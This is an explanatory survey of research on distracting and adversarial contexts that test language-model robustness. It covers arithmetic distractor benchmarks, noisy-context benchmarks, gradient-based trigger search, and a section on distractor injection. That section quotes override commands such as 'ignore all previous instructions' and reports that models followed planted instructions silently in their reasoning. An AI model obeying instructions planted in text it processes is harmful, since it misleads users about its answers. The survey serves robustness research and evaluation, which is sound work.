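# Automated search for distracting contexts that test the robustness of language models

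## What is an adversarial context, and how is resistance to it measured?

An adversarial context is text added to a question to make a language model answer wrongly, without changing the correct answer. Researchers use these contexts to test robustness, meaning whether a model that can answer a question still does so when harmless-looking text surrounds it. They first wrote the contexts by hand or filled them in from templates. Newer methods use a language model to write them and search automatically. A program tries a context, records how often the tested model fails, and develops the contexts that look most promising.

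The additions can be short and ordinary. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was asked "What is made of minerals?" and given four options: alcohol, electricity, car engines and Stonehenge. The model chose Stonehenge, on the grounds that it consists of stone, and dismissed the other three. The researchers then added a sentence before the question, stating that many complex machines rely on minerals for their components, and another after it, about fermentation and byproducts that may contain trace minerals. The model now answered "car engines", on the grounds that complex machines, including car engines, rely on minerals. This reason repeats the sentence about machines almost word for word, and the reply used nothing from the sentence about fermentation. That suggests the sentence about machines caused the change,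 although a model's stated reason is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. A tree search over possible additions produced the example, and *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the final published account of that method.

### Where irrelevant text comes from

Most benchmark questions, like exam questions, include only information relevant to the solution. Real problems usually come with related details that may or may not matter, as Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. Software that runs on language models adds more distractions when a search component fetches documents that only resemble what the user needs, a tool returns faulty output, or a long conversation leaves old material in the model's context.

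*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) simulated these conditions with NoisyBench, a benchmark that adds unneeded text to eleven existing datasets. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, averaged 77.8 without additions. Its average fell to 70.8 with a random document (a relative fall of 9.0%), 62.5 with a random chat history (19.6%), and 48.0 with a passage that another model wrote to suit the question (38.3%). The average is a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down strongly, and the losses varied by dataset. With the tailored passages, the model's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on a dataset that requires combining several retrieved documents.

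Lee and colleagues also connected models to tools such as retrievers and calculators. The tools raised scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones. The researchers attribute the drop to the system treating distracting text as reliable evidence and carrying the resulting errors into later steps.

### Terms

The *target model* is the model being tested, which some papers call the victim model. A *distraction* is text added to a question that is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. The *writer model* is the language model that writes the distraction. Huang and colleagues call it the proxy model, and in their standard set-up the same model was both writer and target. The *search budget* is the number of candidate inputs that a method may try on one question.

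*Answer preservation* is the requirement that the original correct answer remain correct after the change. The test depends on this requirement because if the correct answer changes, a model that changes its answer to match has made no mistake. Shi and colleagues checked their added sentences by hand. Huang and colleagues prompted a language model to judge whether each addition would alter the correct answer, and discarded the candidates that failed.

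Added text can be irrelevant or misleading, and papers do not always distinguish the two. *Irrelevant context* carries no evidence for any answer. In an arithmetic problem from Shi and colleagues, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. They add a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which does not change the answer that Jessica is 24. *Misleading context* hints at a wrong answer without stating it. Huang and colleagues describe their additions as irrelevant, but they instruct the writer model to produce one sentence that indirectly fits a chosen wrong option and makes it seem plausible. The sentence about machines is therefore misleading context, and it is debatable whether a question remains fair after such a hint.

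Distractions also differ from other changes that make models fail, such as paraphrases, single-word replacements and typing errors, which alter the question itself. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lists distracting text separately from these changes. A distraction leaves every word of the question in place, so a failure must come from how the model handles the material around the question.

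Long input is a separate difficulty, because models tend to do worse as a text grows, whatever it contains. Huang and colleagues tried to exclude this effect by limiting the altered question to ten times the original length. Even short questions can grow considerably within that limit, as when the Stonehenge question went from five words to 45.

### Three measures

The smallest unit of measurement is the *success rate* on one input. Let $q$ be a question with correct answer $a$, and let $d$ be a distraction. The researcher gives the combined text to the target model $n$ times, collects the answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and computes the share that is correct:

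$$r(q,d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_j = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues sampled five answers and counted a distraction as successful only when all five were wrong.

Repeated sampling is necessary because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference in the draw can change the rest of the reply. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely candidates, and near zero the software takes the most likely one almost every time.

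Five samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers correctly. A model that answers an input correctly half the time will get all five samples wrong about once in every 32 sets. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.001 in their evaluations, which makes the answers stable even when another answer was almost as likely.

*Average accuracy* summarises many questions and many distractions. For question $i$, let $D_i$ be a fixed set of distractions, and let $c_i(d)$ be 1 if the model answers correctly when distraction $d$ is present and 0 if it does not. With $N$ questions,

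$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{d \in D_i} c_i(d)$$

*Worst-case accuracy* replaces the inner average with a minimum and the fixed set with $P_i$, the set of all distractions that the rules of the test permit:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{d \in P_i} c_i(d)$$

A question counts toward the model's score only if the model answers it correctly under every permitted distraction, so one failure among thousands of successes excludes it.

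The two figures can lie far apart. Suppose that a model faces three questions and that the rules permit exactly four distractions:

| Question | Distraction 1 | Distraction 2 | Distraction 3 | Distraction 4 | Share correct | Correct under all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | wrong | right | 75% | no |
| B | wrong | right | right | right | 75% | no |
| C | right | right | right | right | 100% | yes |
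| All questions | | | | | 83% (10 of 12) | 33% (1 of 3) |

If both wrong answers fell on question A, the average would still be 83%, but the worst-case figure would rise to 67%. The average does not show whether errors are concentrated on a few questions or spread across nearly all of them.

The gap between average and worst-case accuracy also widens as more distractions are permitted. A model that fails on each distraction with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, has an average accuracy of 95% however many distractions there are. But its chance of answering a given question correctly every time is 81% with four distractions, 36% with twenty and under 1% with a hundred. Real failures are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration, but a worst-case figure means little without knowing how many distractions the test allowed.

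Shi and colleagues defined both quantities for their dataset of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences. Micro accuracy is the average accuracy, and macro accuracy is the share of base problems that a method solves no matter which sentence is added. Macro accuracy is a strict standard because the dataset has 58,052 items from 100 base problems, so a method must solve about 580 variants of a problem for that problem to count. With the baseline prompts and no repeated sampling, the models of the time could handle every type of irrelevant sentence for no more than 18% of the problems they had solved in their original form.

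The same divergence appears in newer models when only the wording changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on questions and their paraphrases, using deterministic decoding, which always takes the most likely continuation, to avoid sampling noise. Accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5%, but up to 23% of questions changed between correct and incorrect, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Paraphrases are not distractions, so these figures do not carry over to distracting contexts, but gains and losses on individual questions cancel out in overall accuracy in the same way.

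The average over a test set estimates how often distractions will make a model go wrong in practice. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the distractions in the test set differ from those the model will encounter. The worst case matters when someone may deliberately choose text to distract the model, or when a single failure would have serious consequences.

### Why a search can find weakness but cannot rule it out

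Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random cases are often enough to estimate a system's average performance, but not its worst-case performance. They give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Researchers therefore use search to look for failures deliberately.

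Search has a limit of its own, and it follows from the definition of a minimum. Let $F_i$ be the distractions that a search actually tried on question $i$. They are a subset of the permitted set $P_i$, and the minimum over a subset can never be lower than the minimum over the whole:

$$A_{\text{search}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{d \in F_i} c_i(d) \;\ge\; A_{\text{worst}}$$

The accuracy that remains after a search is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. In the table above, a search that tried only distractions 1 and 2 would find the failure on question B but miss the one on question A, giving an accuracy of 67% instead of the true 33%. One successful distraction is enough to show that the model is not robust on that question, as long as the correct answer has stayed the same and the failure is not a chance result of random sampling. If a search finds no failures, the model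 may be robust, or the search may have missed the distractions that work.

Research on image classifiers shows how large the error can be. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used stronger search methods to attack published defences against small, malicious changes to images. One defence's accuracy fell from 75% in the original style of evaluation to below 10%, and another's fell from 75% to zero. A third defence, which trains the classifier on adversarial images, stayed close to its original 47%. A good score therefore does sometimes reflect real robustness, but the original scores did not show which defences were robust. Uesato and colleagues use the word *obscurity* for the difference between the true risk and the risk that a particular attack reveals.

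For some kinds of change, researchers can also calculate a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Jia and colleagues did this for film reviews in which an attacker may replace each word with one from a list of similar words. The median review had 10^31 permitted versions, far too many to try. To get the upper bound, they measured accuracy under attack by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising candidates, using 60 candidates over 40 rounds. For the lower bound, they calculated, layer by layer, a range wide enough to contain every value the model could produce under any combination of replacements. If no value in the final range leads to a wrong label, the model is guaranteed to be right on all permitted versions of that review.

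For a network trained specifically for this guarantee, the upper and lower bounds on worst-case accuracy were 75.0% and 74.2%, a gap of only 0.8 percentage points. For a similar network whose training simply included extra altered examples, the bounds were 35.2% and 0.3%, so its worst-case accuracy could lie anywhere between them. A reader who saw only the search result could not tell how wide this range was.

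This way of calculating a lower bound doesn't work for distractions in free prose, because it needs a list of permitted replacements for each word, and nobody can list every plausible sentence that leaves an answer unchanged. Jia and colleagues left even the insertion of single words to future work. A study that searches for distractions therefore reports only an upper bound, which a more thorough search can lower even if the model stays the same.

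## What have hand-written and template distractions shown?

Before researchers automated the search for distractions, they tested models with *fixed test sets*, which give every model the same prewritten distractions. The writers could not adapt the text to a particular model's mistakes, so they had to decide in advance what might distract a model. Researchers still build tests this way, and several from 2025 and 2026 cause large drops in performance. The newer tests often use a language model to write the text, but the text does not change once testing begins.

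### One irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues built their 2023 arithmetic dataset, GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that researchers commonly use to test models. They drew 1,000 problems at random from the training portion of GSM8K and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. This is reasonable, because a wrong answer suggests distraction only if the model could solve the original problem. But it also slightly raises the scores on the original problems, so a small part of the later drop may come from the selection. Sixty of the 100 problems take two reasoning steps, and the others take up to seven.

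Each test item is a base problem with one extra sentence directly before the question. The extra sentence comes from a template with blanks for a person and a number. In one base problem, Jeanne has five tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides. An on-topic template for it is "[ROLE] rides [NUMBER] kilometers to the bus station every day", while an off-topic one gives somebody's shoe size. The person is either connected with a character in the problem, such as Jeanne's father, or a stranger, such as Ada. The number is either in range (within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution) or far outside that range. Shi and colleagues combined these choices freely, so a few problems yielded many items.

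To save money they tested models on a random sample of 4,000 items, about 40 for each base problem. The two models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were OpenAI systems of the GPT-3 family that the company has long since replaced, so the scores are now history. The researchers compared several ways of prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model an example problem with its intermediate steps written out, and a variant leaves out the example and only asks the model to think step by step. In least-to-most prompting, the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. In program prompting, it writes a short Python program, which a computer then runs. The results for code-davinci-002 were as follows:

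| Prompting method | Original problems solved | Altered problems solved | Base problems solved in every sampled variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Least-to-most | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Program | 83% | 54.4% | 5% |
| Chain of thought without an example | 44% | 29.0% | 1% |

The last column shows macro accuracy, the stricter of the two scores. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model still solved nearly three quarters of the altered problems, but it solved every sampled variant of only six base problems. Macro accuracy also depends on the size of the sample, since testing on every variant in the full dataset could only have lowered it or left it unchanged.

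The two scores can rank methods differently. With text-davinci-003, least-to-most prompting beat chain of thought on the average (76.3% against 68.4%) but lost on the strict score (5% against 9%). Least-to-most prompting made fewer errors, but they were spread across more of the base problems.

Because the templates vary one feature at a time, the researchers could also see which features matter. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of the problems with off-topic sentences and 63.1% of those with on-topic ones, a gap of almost 18 points. Accuracy was about 8 points lower when the sentence used a name connected with the problem instead of a stranger's, and about 4 points lower when its number was similar in size to those in the problem instead of far out of range. Sentences therefore lowered accuracy more when they were more like the rest of the problem, and their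 topic had a much larger effect than the size of their number.

The wrong answers show that an added sentence can lead a model to use an irrelevant number or to leave out a relevant one. In one problem, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. Under least-to-most prompting, the model applied the ten months to Maria's soap and answered $960. Under chain-of-thought prompting, it did not use the ten, but it left out the fact that each bar lasts two months and answered $96.

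Two arithmetic tests from 2024 used the same idea. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that appear to call for a calculation but do not, and named this part of their test NoOp, for "no operation". In their best-known example, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Models subtracted the five, although a kiwi's size does not affect the count. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues' GSM-Plus, another set of variations on GSM8K, includes "distractor insertion", which adds sentences that are on the problem's topic but contribute nothing to its solution. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), this significantly lowered scores even for the larger and more advanced models of the time.

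### Problems built as graphs

GSM-IC adds exactly one sentence to each problem, so it cannot show how much harm a fifth or fifteenth sentence would do. Adding more by hand is laborious because someone must check that each new sentence doesn't change the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues avoided this checking in their dataset, GSM-DC, by generating each problem and its distractions from a diagram (*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, EMNLP 2025).

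The diagram is a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point stands for a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means the second depends on the first. Suppose A is 3, B is A plus 1, and C is 4 times B. If the question asks for C, the solution path is A, B, C. The program then adds quantities that are not on this path. It might make D the sum of A, B and C, and give E a value of its own. Nothing on the path depends on D or E, so adding them cannot change the answer.

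Next, the program translates the graph into sentences about shops on various sites. In a short example, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The answer is four, and the sentence about the Engineering Campus is the distraction.

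Yang and colleagues can set the number of reasoning steps, the number of distractions, and where each distraction sits in the graph, for instance whether it builds on a quantity the solution needs. They do not control its position in the text, because the program shuffles the distracting sentences among the useful ones. GSM-DC therefore provides no evidence on whether a distraction does more harm near the beginning or end of a problem.

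The format also lets a program check the model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Step accuracy* requires every intermediate equation to be correct and to use only quantities the model has already defined. *Path accuracy* ignores arithmetic errors and measures whether the model used the right quantities. Another score measures only whether the final answer is correct.

The researchers tested six models on problems with two to five reasoning steps and one to fifteen distractions, using 100 problems for each combination. Accuracy fell for all six models as the number of distractions increased. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta dropped from 43% with one distraction to 19% with fifteen, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 dropped from 26% to 2%. Every problem had at least one distraction, so these figures do not show how much the first one lowered accuracy.

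Yang and colleagues describe the growth of errors with a power law. If $m$ is the number of distractions and $s$ the number of reasoning steps, the error rate $E$ roughly follows

$$E(m; s) \propto m^{\delta(s)}$$

where a larger exponent $\delta$ means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta they report an exponent of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems, and conclude that distractions do more harm when the reasoning is longer.

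The reported exponent for five steps does not fit the reported accuracies, which are firmer evidence than the formula. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by about 3.8 between one distraction and fifteen, but Grok-3-Beta's step accuracies correspond to error rates of 57% and 81%, an increase by a factor of only 1.4. Starting from 57%, a curve with the reported exponent would pass 100% by the fourth distraction.

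Final-answer accuracy fell less than step accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict answer format, which the models learned from five worked examples in the prompt. Guessing may also have helped, because all arithmetic in GSM-DC is modulo 5 to keep the numbers small. Only the remainder after division by five counts, so a random guess is right about one time in five. A fall in GSM-DC's step accuracy is not directly comparable with a fall in GSM-IC accuracy, which counts only the final answer.

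### Passages matched to the question

School arithmetic is a narrow field, and by 2025 the strongest models could do most of it. Lee and colleagues' NoisyBench has 2,766 questions on retrieval, reasoning, social bias and tool use. It adds random documents from a question-answering dataset and random chats from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

For the retrieval tasks, the texts matched to the question are confusing documents supplied by the original benchmarks. For other tasks, the researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Pro to write a passage that looks helpful but contributes nothing. A language model then checked that each passage left the question intact and, in a second round, that it neither contained nor implied the correct answer. These checks removed 2.7% of the items.

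Averaged over the eleven datasets, the matching texts caused the largest loss for all seven models, but results on single datasets could differ. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining several documents, random documents lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's score from 70.0 to 41.0, while the matching texts lowered it only to 63.3. Stronger models were not clearly more robust. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest average score without distractions but lost 38.3% of it, compared with 30.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

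The study's headline drop of up to 80% comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose harmonic mean across eleven scores fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The harmonic mean exaggerates this fall because the model scored only 0.8 on one of the tool-use tasks. The ordinary average of the same scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or by about 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the ordinary average fell by 29%, compared with 38% for the harmonic mean. These are still large losses, and the scoring was lenient. On datasets without a comparable scoring rule of their own, Lee and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers was correct, so a model could get seven wrong and still earn credit.

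The study also supports GSM-IC's finding that the resemblance between the added text and the question matters. Lee and colleagues measured how similar each added text was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer additions did not lead to longer outputs, so the length of the added text does not explain the extra reasoning. When the researchers increased the number of matching texts from zero to ten, the models also became steadily less certain of the words they produced.

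### Distractions that contain instructions

Some newer tests add text that contains instructions for the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They inserted a second task into the prompt: a competition mathematics problem, a programming problem, a logic puzzle, a sequence of brackets to complete, or simple arithmetic. They also added an instruction that conflicted with the main task. In the multiple-choice test, for example, the instruction was to always choose option E.

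For comparison, the researchers also inserted bare commands without a second task, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for some of these additions. The last column shows the average for four kinds of bare command.

| Model | No addition | Arithmetic | Programming | Logic puzzle | Bare command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
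| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 99.0% | 89.9% | 87.2% | 84.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 49.4% | 17.1% | 31.7% | 50.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3% | 16.8% | 23.1% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0% | under 1% | 12.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9% | 2.8% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 13.1% |

In their summary, Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 60%, but their table includes several larger drops. DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 88 percentage points, while Anthropic's Claude-3.7-Sonnet lost at most 14. The difficulty of the second task made little difference, since simple arithmetic often reduced accuracy as much as a logic puzzle did.

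For most of the models, a bare command (last column) did about as much damage as a command with a task attached, although Zhang and colleagues present the second task as a special danger to models that reason at length. The clearest exception is DeepSeek-Llama-8B, which fell to 17.1% with programming problems but only to 50.4% with bare commands. In the other cases, the failure looks mainly like following the wrong instruction, which researchers call prompt injection when an outsider plants the instruction. In the GSM-IC failures, by contrast, the added sentence contained no instruction, and the model used it anyway.

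The effect also depended on position, with the addition doing more harm at the end of the prompt than at the start or in the middle. The researchers describe this as a strong recency bias, meaning that the models give too much weight to what comes last.

A model can follow a planted instruction in its reasoning without mentioning it in the final answer, so a user who sees only the answer would have no sign of the distraction. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to sort the distracted responses. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, the reasoning worked on the planted task but the final answer did not mention it, compared with 30% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet.

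Documents can contain instructions that nobody planted, such as a note to the editor in a draft, or a line like "Output as JSON" (a request for a particular data format) in text copied from a website. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on such leftovers in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, using a benchmark called DistractionIF. Each item has one main instruction, such as to translate a text or extract the names from it, and the text contains three stray instructions. The researchers drew these from a list of more than 40 and had Gemini-3-Pro work them into the text as casual remarks, notes or forwarded messages.

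A response passes only if it carries out the main task, resists all three stray instructions and has the right format. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the responses. The researchers checked 200 of its judgements per model for a selection of models and found few disagreements.

Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the larger ones did worse. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of the items, the 8-billion-parameter model passed about 59%, and the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. The difference is magnified because a model passes an item only if it meets all five requirements. If it met each requirement independently of the others, pass rates of 66% and 37.6% would correspond to meeting each one 92% and 82% of the time, respectively.

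Su and colleagues call this trend an inverse scaling law, but the evidence is weak. The trend comes from one model family, and the leading commercial models generally did better than the rest, although none resisted every stray instruction. The models also differ in design as well as size. The largest Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each word, while the smaller ones use all of theirs. Reasoning lowered the scores of the ordinary Qwen3 models up to about 32 billion parameters and raised those of all three mixture-of-experts models. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of size and design in this result.

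To explain the trend, they measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of $N$ words or word fragments $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each fragment after reading the ones before it. Su and colleagues compared answers that had followed the stray instructions with correct answers to the same items. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the average perplexity of the distracted answers was 2.24 times that of the correct ones. For the version with 32 billion parameters the ratio was only 1.30. They conclude that larger models distinguish less sharply between right and wrong behaviour.

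At least part of this may have a simpler explanation. The largest Qwen3 model wrote all the distracted answers, whereas Gemini-3-Pro wrote the correct ones. A large Qwen3 model may easily predict text written by an even larger Qwen3 model, whatever its content.

### What the builders control and what they must guess

A fixed test lets researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant. Shi and colleagues could change a name and keep the rest of the problem the same, Yang and colleagues could add a distraction without affecting the solution, and Su and colleagues could move the main instruction to a different message. Other teams can give the same items to a new model years later and compare its score with the old ones. Because the text isn't tailored to any one model's weaknesses, a difference in scores is more likely to reflect the models than the effort put into attacking each one.

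A test may not treat models equally if one of them helped to write it. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote many of the matching passages in NoisyBench, and Gemini-3-Pro wrote the texts, correct answers and grading criteria for DistractionIF. Each model was also tested on the benchmark it helped to write. A model might find its own writing unusually distracting or unusually easy to ignore, and neither study separates this effect from the model's general robustness.

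Writing distractions by hand or from templates gives researchers control, but they must guess what will distract a model. For GSM-IC, they chose to add one sentence and decided where to put it and which handful of templates to use. For GSM-DC, they used stock sentences about numbers of shops, and Yang and colleagues list this limited language as a weakness of their dataset. Zhang and colleagues chose five kinds of task, and Su and colleagues wrote their list of stray instructions before they tested any model. The losses in 2025 and 2026 show that such guesses can expose serious failures without any search. They do not show which test is hardest, because a lower harmonic mean, a lower step accuracy and a failure on one of five requirements cannot be compared directly.

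The results can also correct guesses about what makes a distraction harmful. Shi and colleagues varied the size of the number in their sentences and found that it mattered much less than the topic. Zhang and colleagues included both easy and hard tasks and found the easy ones about as harmful. But a fixed test can compare only the alternatives its builders wrote into it, so it will miss a model's vulnerability to any kind of sentence they didn't think of.

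## How did automated search for misleading text begin?

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), published six years before GSM-IC, Jia and Liang tried two ways of producing distracting text for SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The first method used rules to build a sentence, which people then corrected. The second used a program to search for any words that lowered the target model's score. Both methods added the new text to the end of the paragraph and changed nothing else.

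### A decoy sentence and a word search

The rule-based method, AddSent, starts with a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one from a short list that the researchers wrote, in this case "Central Park". About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This statement shares many words with the original question but answers a different one.

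Because the rules often produce clumsy English, five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three more reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent then searches the remaining versions, at most five, by giving each one to the target model and keeping the one that causes the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent skips this search and adds one approved sentence at random.

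The second method, AddAny, has no rules about meaning or grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through their positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that lowers the model's expected score the most. It makes up to six passes and stops once the model's preferred answer is entirely wrong. If three passes are not enough, it adds four new random strings and continues with all five. For a ten-word question, this takes about 300 queries per pass for each string, or up to roughly 5,400 in all. A variant, AddCommon, tries only the common words and not the words of the question.

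The table gives average F1 scores for four versions of two models and for crowd workers who answered the same questions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one.

| Added text | Four models | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent: one approved sentence at random | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent: the worst of up to five approved sentences | 31.3 | 79.5 |
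| AddCommon: ten common words, chosen by search | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny: ten words, chosen by search, question words allowed | 6.7 | not tested |

AddSent also lowered the scores of twelve other models that Jia and Liang had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence was about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean". Jia and Liang call this weakness *overstability*, meaning that the model treats a sentence as an answer because it resembles the question, even though the changed details make it irrelevant.

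Human readers lost 13.1 points on AddSent but only 3.4 on AddOneSent, mostly because AddSent counts the worst of several results. People make occasional mistakes, so if five groups answer a question, one may well get it wrong whatever the added sentence is. When readers went wrong on AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models, which supports this explanation. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison, and the models still lost about 32 points on it.

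AddSent needed up to eight people for each sentence, and its sentences were predictable. Jia and Liang retrained one model on raw AddSent sentences, which raised its score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few stock answers.

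AddAny lowered scores far more than AddSent, but its strings were gibberish, and much of the drop was specific to the model used in the search. That model scored 7.6 on the strings, while a model of the other type scored 57.1. AddSent sentences chosen against the first model transferred better, with the first model scoring 27.3 and the other 40.3. AddAny also needed the probability that the model gave to each possible answer. With only the final answer, most single-word changes would leave the score unchanged, giving the search little guidance.

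### Using gradients to choose the words

AddAny measured a word's effect by trying it, whereas a program can use a *gradient* to estimate the effect of every possible word at once. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the model's output is from a chosen answer. The model represents its input as numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Calculating the gradient requires running the model once forwards and once backwards through its layers, and therefore requires access to the model's internal parameters.

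Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, applied this to single characters. At each position $i$ of the text, the input has one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present equals 1 and the rest equal 0. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss $J$ is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

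Here $J$ measures the distance from the correct label, and the program makes the replacement with the largest estimated increase in $J$. It then recalculates the gradient and looks for the next replacement. A *beam search* keeps the ten most promising sequences of changes at each step instead of only the best.

The target was a classifier that sorted news reports into four subjects. In a report about Soweto's hundredth birthday, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the label from World (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95% confidence). When allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters, the method made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the texts with at least 90% confidence. The changes lowered human accuracy only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

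Replacing whole words was much harder, because it often changes the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the model should change its verdict. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar representations and the same part of speech, and excluded function words. Under these rules they could make only 41 misleading examples, 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly.

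HotFlip also started afresh on every text, learning nothing from earlier examples, which *White-to-Black* (2019) lists among the method's main drawbacks. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked instead for a single string, or *trigger*, that misleads a model when added to many different inputs. Adding a trigger also partly avoids HotFlip's difficulty preserving meaning, since the original words stay in place.

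If $s$ is the trigger, $x$ an input from a collection $\mathcal{X}$, $f$ the model and $\tilde{y}$ the wrong answer that the attacker wants, the aim is to find

$$s^* = \arg\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}} \big[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(s; x)) \big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ now measures the distance from the wrong answer, so the search tries to lower it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. Each word has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The estimated effect of replacing a trigger word with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ is

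$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}$$

Suppose the present word has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). A candidate at (0, 1) differs from the present word by (−1, 1), which gives an estimate of −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. A candidate at (2, 1) differs by (1, 1), which gives 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. Only the first candidate looks useful, and the program has found this without running either one through the model. The same gradient is enough to rank the whole vocabulary.

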